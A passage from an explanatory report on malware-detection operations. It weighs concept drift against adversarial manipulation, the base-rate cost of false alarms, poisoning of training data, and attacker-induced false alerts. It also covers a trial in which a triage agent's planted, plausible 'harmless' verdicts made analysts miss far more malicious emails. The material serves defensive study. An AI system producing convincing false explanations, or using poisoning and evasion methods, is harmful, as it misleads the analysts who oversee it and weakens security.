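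None of these studies had analysts try to distinguish drift from manipulation. Research on how well analysts explain their decisions is rare. Moosmann and colleagues reviewed 257 documents and found only one earlier study that tested this with practitioners from security operations centres, and it had four participants.

### From a label to the training data

Adding a file to the training data requires a stricter check than giving a verdict on it. A sandbox run that finds nothing is weak evidence that a file is harmless, as the Android test with 39 missed malicious apps showed. Such a run may be enough to let one employee use a messaging app, but not to add the app to the training data as a harmless example.

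A correctly labeled app can still be unsafe to train on, because harmless apps can be part of a poisoning attack. If nobody can explain why the 31 similar apps in the earlier table arrived together, the team can let them run but keep them out of training.

Recording the cause separately from the label, with "unknown" allowed as an answer, would also help. Otherwise people can easily take "harmless" to mean "safe to learn from". Researchers could later use these records to help test whether analysts can identify causes, if someone checks a sample of them.

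### When an AI agent reads the alarms first

AI agents now do some first-line triage, which changes what analysts see. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts suspicious emails reported by employees. 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails. One group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, another unknowingly got the emails in the agent's order, and a third worked without the agent.

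Analysts using the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute when the agent made no mistakes, and 3.1 times as many under more pessimistic assumptions. Most of the gain came from the agent closing emails it classified as harmless, which analysts could then skip.

In the trial, Bono also tested the effect of agent errors by giving malicious emails a "harmless" verdict with a plausible reason. Analysts who saw the verdict missed 46% of these emails, while those working without the agent missed 17%. Analysts shown a false "malicious" verdict were not significantly more likely to classify a harmless email as malicious.

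A new malware family or a successful evasion attempt could lead the agent to make the same kind of mistake, a "harmless" verdict with a convincing explanation. In normal use, the agent closes such cases before an analyst sees them. A drift flag could send some of them to an analyst, but the trial didn't include drift or novelty flags. Since analysts caught far more of these emails without the agent's opinion, it may be better for them to judge flagged cases before seeing its verdict.

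Agents may also create new work. The University at Buffalo describes a study based on 32 interviews with security professionals, who now review fewer cases but get much more supporting material with each one. The study calls the work of judging this material "explanation load". Language models can make the material easier to read. The 2026 survey of alert screening describes a system that gives a language model network protocol details and other context. Analysts judged its explanations more accurate and useful than those of a model without that context. But those ratings don't show whether the analysts would notice a convincing but wrong explanation, which many participants in Bono's trial failed to do.

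## What it costs to treat every anomaly as an attack

An operator who treats every anomaly as an attack has to investigate, block or hold back every file the drift detector flags. How much of this is unnecessary depends heavily on how rare manipulation is. When nearly all files are unmanipulated, even a good drift detector produces mostly false alarms.

### How many flags are attacks

Here is an example with invented numbers. A company's systems receive 100,000 files a day, 100 of them manipulated. The drift detector flags 90% of the manipulated files and 1% of the rest:

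100 × 0.90 = 90 true flags

99,900 × 0.01 = 999 false flags

Of the 1,089 flagged files, 90 (about 8%) are manipulated. Reviewing all 1,089 at ten minutes each takes about 180 hours, or an eight-hour day for 23 people.

The general formula is

share of flags that are attacks = rt / [rt + (1 − r)f]

where r is the share of files that are manipulated (the base rate), t is the share of those that the detector flags, and f is the share of other files that it flags. The table changes only the base rate.

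| Manipulated files a day | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are attacks | Hours to clear all flags | Analyst time per attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.09% | 167 | 185 hours |
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 168 | 19 hours |
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% | 182 | 2 hours |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% | 315 | 21 minutes |

The workload is almost the same in the first three rows because nearly all of it comes from false flags. Lowering the false-flag rate would help much more than raising the detection rate. If the detector flagged 0.1% of the other files instead of 1%, then with 100 attacks, 47% of flags would be true, and reviewing every flag would take 32 hours. Catching all 100 manipulated files instead of 90% of them would add only ten true flags.

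A flag counts as false here if nobody manipulated the file, so some of the 999 files would still be ordinary malware, which analysts also want to find. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, note that 94% of the apps in the AndroZoo collection are benign. If the false flags had the same mix, about 60 of them would be malware, and the number could be higher if malware changes faster than legitimate software.

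The 90% detection rate may be too high, though. When Chen and colleagues tested CADE with a realistic majority of benign apps, it often failed to distinguish new malware families from benign apps. Careful manipulation is probably harder to detect than a new family because the attacker is trying to make the file look ordinary.

### How common manipulation is

There seems to be no good measurement of the share of files that attackers manipulate. The closest evidence is *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 139 people working with machine learning. Three (about 2%) reported an evasion attack and two (about 1%) reported poisoning. One of the poisoning reports seems to have described a malware family that was too common in the data. This kind of confusion between drift and manipulation makes such figures unreliable.

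These figures are shares of respondents, so they can't be used as r in the formula. A single respondent might have seen one manipulated file or thousands. Only about a tenth of the respondents' organisations were in IT security. Respondents could also report only the attacks they noticed, which may exclude manipulated files that their detectors let through.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using a model's gradients to evade network intrusion detection. Real attackers rarely have access to the model, and simple changes that require no knowledge of it are more practical. But *Trident* notes that malware developers often test their programs on public scanners.

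These observations are compatible because testing against public scanners takes little effort and requires no knowledge of any particular detector. The base rate therefore depends on whether such testing counts as manipulation. Suppose 6% of the 100,000 files are malware and attackers tested a third of those this way. If that testing counts, there would be 2,000 manipulated files a day, and about 65% of flags would be attacks. If only files tailored to this company's detector count, there might be one a week, and well under 0.1% of flags would be attacks.

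### When security software removes legitimate files

Treating an anomaly as an attack may also mean blocking or deleting a file before anyone has looked at it. On 13 January 2023, an update to Microsoft's security software, Defender, made one of its rules match harmless files. The rule was supposed to stop Office macros, small programs inside documents, from calling certain Windows functions. Instead, it deleted files, mainly the shortcuts people use to open their programs (Woodgate, 2023, *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*).

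The error affected only customers who had set the rule to block and had installed one of four faulty updates. Microsoft released a corrected version, but it did not restore the deleted shortcuts. The company published scripts that could recreate them for many of the affected programs, and it was still revising its instructions ten days later. Administrators at every affected company had to repair the damage caused by a single automatic update.

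One false detection can affect many programs at once if they share code. ITPro's *Microsoft Defender causes 'mass confusion' after legitimate apps trigger ransomware alerts* describes an update that mistook Slack, Chrome, Edge and other popular software for the Hive ransomware. The false alarms affected programs built on Chromium or Electron, two widely used codebases.

Faulty detection rules, rather than drift flags, caused these incidents. A more recent case is closer to presuming an attack, because Microsoft was responding to a real one. Attackers had obtained code-signing certificates, which identify a program's publisher, from DigiCert. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates, and Microsoft added a rule to Defender to catch malicious ones. *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the rule was too broad and flagged legitimate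 DigiCert root certificates after an update on 30 April. Defender removed them from some computers, and some organisations rebuilt whole systems because they believed the systems were infected.

Windows uses root certificates to decide which other certificates to trust. *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert Root Certificates as malware*, a notice on a government cybersecurity site in Azerbaijan, warns that the error could disrupt secure connections and checks on signed software. A valid signature is one of the better signs that an odd program is legitimate, so this response to an attack could have deprived analysts of evidence they need to clear other files.

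### Alarms that an attacker causes on purpose

Korycki and Krawczyk's warning that attackers can waste analysts' time also applies to network alarms. In *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks*, Ahsan and Liu (2026) studied a form of manipulation that is the reverse of evasion, in which an attacker designs harmless traffic to set off a detector. The attacker needs control of one device on the network but no access to the detector or its training data.

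Ahsan and Liu tested four neural networks built to detect attacks on industrial devices. One classified 80.19% of the harmless messages crafted by an attacker as attacks, and the other three classified all of them as attacks. The first network's confidence was above 0.9 in 95% of its wrong classifications, so a system that withholds only uncertain classifications would have let nearly all of its false alarms through. The SHAP explanations correctly gave a large role to features that the attacker had changed, but an analyst would still have had to find out that the traffic was harmless.

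Ahsan and Liu estimated the effect on a security team by simulating a queue in which the team handles alerts in order of arrival. Each alert takes 30 seconds, so the team can clear 120 an hour. Between 115 and 119 arrive each hour. False alerts make up between 0.8% and 16% of the total and are spread evenly, while genuine ones come at random times.

According to the paper's list of contributions, waiting time over a day rose from 9.49 to 11.41 hours. This increase of 1.92 hours is consistent with the delay of up to two hours given in the abstract. Over a single hour, waiting time rose from 56 to 154 seconds.

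However, the daily figures are almost certainly totals for all genuine alerts. Ahsan and Liu write that they report cumulative waiting time, although they later call it an average. An average wait of nine hours would require a backlog of more than 1,100 alerts, and a team that can clear alerts faster than they arrive would not build one up in a day. Spread over roughly 2,400 to 2,800 genuine alerts a day, an extra 1.92 hours is only two or three seconds per alert.

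The simulation may also understate what an attacker could do. It keeps the total number of alerts fixed, so the false alarms replace genuine ones instead of adding to them. Suppose a team can handle 120 alerts an hour and gets 117 genuine ones, and an attacker adds 20. The team falls behind by 17 alerts an hour, and after a day a new alert has to wait about 3.4 hours. A team working close to its limit is therefore vulnerable to a fairly small number of extra alarms.

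The obvious fix is adversarial training, which here means retraining the detector on the crafted traffic with the label "harmless". This worked on that traffic, but for the network that had resisted best, the share of port scans labelled correctly fell from 51% to zero, and the share of SQL injections, which are attacks on databases, fell from 92% to 19%. The share of password attacks labelled correctly rose from 14% to 89%, and their F1 score rose from 24 to 59. Overall accuracy fell only from 95% to 94%, because most of the test traffic was harmless and the network still labelled it correctly. Another network's accuracy dropped to about 52%.

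Most of the new errors confused one attack with another. The retrained network labelled nearly all port scans as a flooding attack and about 73% of SQL injections as password attacks. An alarm would still go off in those cases, but analysts would start by looking for the wrong kind of attack.

False alarms also make people less willing to act on real ones. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) warns of a "boy who cried wolf" effect, in which even a fairly low false alarm rate leads users to ignore warnings. In the base-rate example, an analyst who dismissed every flag without opening it would be right 92% of the time. If tired analysts dismiss half of the detector's 90 true flags, they act on only 45.

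This is dangerous because real attacks can look like false alarms. *Security Software False Positives* (2026) advises users to be extremely careful before deciding a detection is wrong, because attackers work hard to make malicious files look legitimate. Users may be less likely to follow that advice after a security product has just wrongly deleted their shortcuts.

### A detector that stops learning

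Excluding suspicious files from the training data protects the next version of the model from poisoning, but it also removes the files it could learn the most from. The Android detector mentioned earlier, whose F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in six months, comes from the study by Chen and colleagues.

They also compared a detector that never learned from new apps with ones that added 200 labelled apps a month. Over seven years, the fixed detector missed an average of 38% of malware, compared with 14% for the best earlier method of choosing which apps to label and 9% for their own method. Their method also raised false alarms on 0.48% of benign apps, down from 0.86% with the earlier method.

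Both methods used the same number of labels, so the choice of apps mattered. The new method did better partly because it selected samples from the malware family that caused the most missed detections, while the earlier method did not. The detector gets these unfamiliar samples wrong, and a strict policy of treating every anomaly as an attack would keep many of them out of training until someone cleared them.

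*REPLICANT* (2026), a study of attacks on malware detectors, reports that detectors without updates had an average F1 score of 26.7 out of 100 over three years. Regular updates raised the average to 49.8. *DRIFT* (2026) studied detectors of the web addresses that malware generates automatically. Models trained on data from 2023 got much worse within one or two years, and even yearly retraining gave only short-lived improvements.

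An operator can't assume that a month without new training data always reduces a detector's performance by the same amount, because the loss varies between types of software and over time. Alam and colleagues found that detectors without updates still did well on BODMAS, the collection of Windows files, so a long quarantine would probably do less harm there than on Android. In the tests by Haque and colleagues, F1 fell sharply between 2016 and 2017 and again between 2023 and 2024, but it was higher from 2019 to 2022 than in 2018.

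These comparisons may exaggerate the harm of treating every anomaly as an attack, since a detector that excludes only flagged files can still learn from the rest. But an operator who stops all training whenever the data look strange would stop at the points when Berruz Chungata and colleagues found retraining most useful. They retrained their models only when they detected drift, and reached nearly the accuracy of retraining on every new batch. Models that were never retrained did much worse.

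A detector can also become more robust while still learning from new data. *REPLICANT* tested detectors against an attacker with full knowledge of the model. The attacker succeeded 99.9% of the time against an ordinary detector and 0.1% of the time against one trained on manipulated examples. Adding regular updates to the second detector raised the success rate to 19.4%. Retraining on both clean and manipulated examples at each update kept it to 0.6%, with an F1 of 49.0, almost as good as with ordinary updates. Li and colleagues got a worse result with Windows malware, where protection against one attacker did little against another, so the benefit may depend on the detector and the attacks tested.

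### When an investigation is worth it

The harm described so far comes mostly from false alarms, but one missed attack can do more damage than a great many of them. Berruz Chungata and colleagues point out that a single malicious file that gets through can bring down machines or hold an organisation's data for ransom. If an investigation costs $10 and a ransomware attack costs $1 million, preventing one attack pays for 100,000 investigations.

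Let p be the probability that a flagged file is an attack, M the cost of missing the attack and I the cost of an investigation. Investigating costs I either way, while skipping the investigation has an expected cost of p × M. As with the earlier rule for withholding verdicts, the operator should escalate the file to an analyst when

p × M > I

This assumes that an investigation always finds the attack in time to prevent the damage. If it succeeds only half the time, the left side should be half as large.

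In the base-rate example, the probability p that a flag is a real attack is 90/1,089, or about 8.3%. If an analyst costs $60 an hour, a ten-minute investigation costs $10 and is worthwhile if a missed attack would cost more than about $121, as almost any real intrusion would. Investigating every flag would cost $10,890 a day, which would be worth it if it prevented one $50,000 loss. The fact that 92% of flags are false is therefore a weak argument against investigating them.

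The argument against investigating every flag is stronger when attacks are rarer or less harmful. With one manipulated file a day instead of 100, p falls to 0.09%, and investigating a flag is worthwhile only if a missed attack would cost more than about $11,000. If missing a piece of adware costs $1,000, investigating a flag for it makes sense at 100 manipulated files a day, when the expected loss from ignoring it is $83, but not at one a day, when the expected loss is 90 cents.

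An operator can also use a different p for each flag. A program with a trail of test uploads may be much more likely to be an attack than a signed update that thousands of customers have installed. M varies too, since a manipulated file on a payroll server could do more harm than one on a spare laptop.

The rule assumes that the operator can always hire more analysts at the same price. Suppose the team in the example has only 40 hours a day, enough for 240 flags. If it opens flags at random, it finds about 20 of the 90 attacks. If it can use outside evidence to pick out 200 flags that contain 60 of the attacks, it can open those first and find about 61. Opening one flag now means leaving another unopened, so if all investigations take the same time, the team should start with the flags that have the highest p × M.

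Flooding the team with false alarms also lowers p. If somebody adds 2,000 harmless but strange files to the day's flags, p falls from 8.3% to 2.9%. Each flag may still pass the test, but clearing them all would take 515 hours instead of 180.

### Matching the response to the risk

Blocking a file has a different cost from investigating it, so it needs a different threshold. If B is the cost of blocking a legitimate file until someone clears it, blocking is better than letting the file run when

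p × M > (1 − p) × B

If the probability of an attack is 8.3%, blocking is justified only when a missed attack would do at least about 11 times as much harm as a mistaken block. At that probability, an operator might reasonably block an unknown game, since losing it for a day does little harm, but leave a root certificate in place while an analyst checks it, because removing it could break many other programs.

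Training needs a separate decision, as explained earlier, so the options have different effects on harmless software, evasion and poisoning:

| Response | If the file is harmless | If it is evasion | If it is poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the flag and do nothing else | No harm | The malware runs and may enter the training data | The next version may learn from it |
| Keep it out of training but let it run | The detector learns about new software later | The malware runs | The next version is safe from this file |
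| Block it but leave it in the training data | Someone loses the use of a program | The malware can't run | The next version may learn from it |
| Block it and keep it out of training | Both costs of a false alarm | Most of the damage stops | The next version is safe from this file |

Treating every anomaly as an attack means applying the last row to all 1,089 flags, which blocks 999 files that nobody manipulated. A graded response could keep all 1,089 files out of training, let most of them run, and block only those that pass the second test. This has little downside at first, because the held files are only about 1% of the day's total and nobody has to open them immediately.

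The main weakness of keeping suspicious files out of training is that disguised malware can still evade detection and steal data. The operator therefore also needs to investigate or temporarily block files with a high p × M.

In less urgent cases, it can help to record what a rule would have done. Microsoft had advised customers with missing shortcuts to switch the faulty rule from block mode to audit mode, in which Defender logs matches without acting on them. An operator that tries a new drift rule this way for a week can see how many legitimate programs the rule would have blocked. Underhill also recommends testing updates on a few machines before installing them everywhere.

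Files held out of training also need a process for releasing them. If the F1 score in Chen and colleagues' experiment had declined steadily, it would have fallen by about 0.04 a month, so holding files for a week or two might do little harm, but holding them indefinitely could leave the detector badly out of date. Releasing them automatically after a fixed time would also be risky, since an attacker trying to poison the detector could wait. It would be safer to release files once an analyst has confirmed the label and found a credible reason why they appeared, starting with the groups that account for most of the detector's errors.
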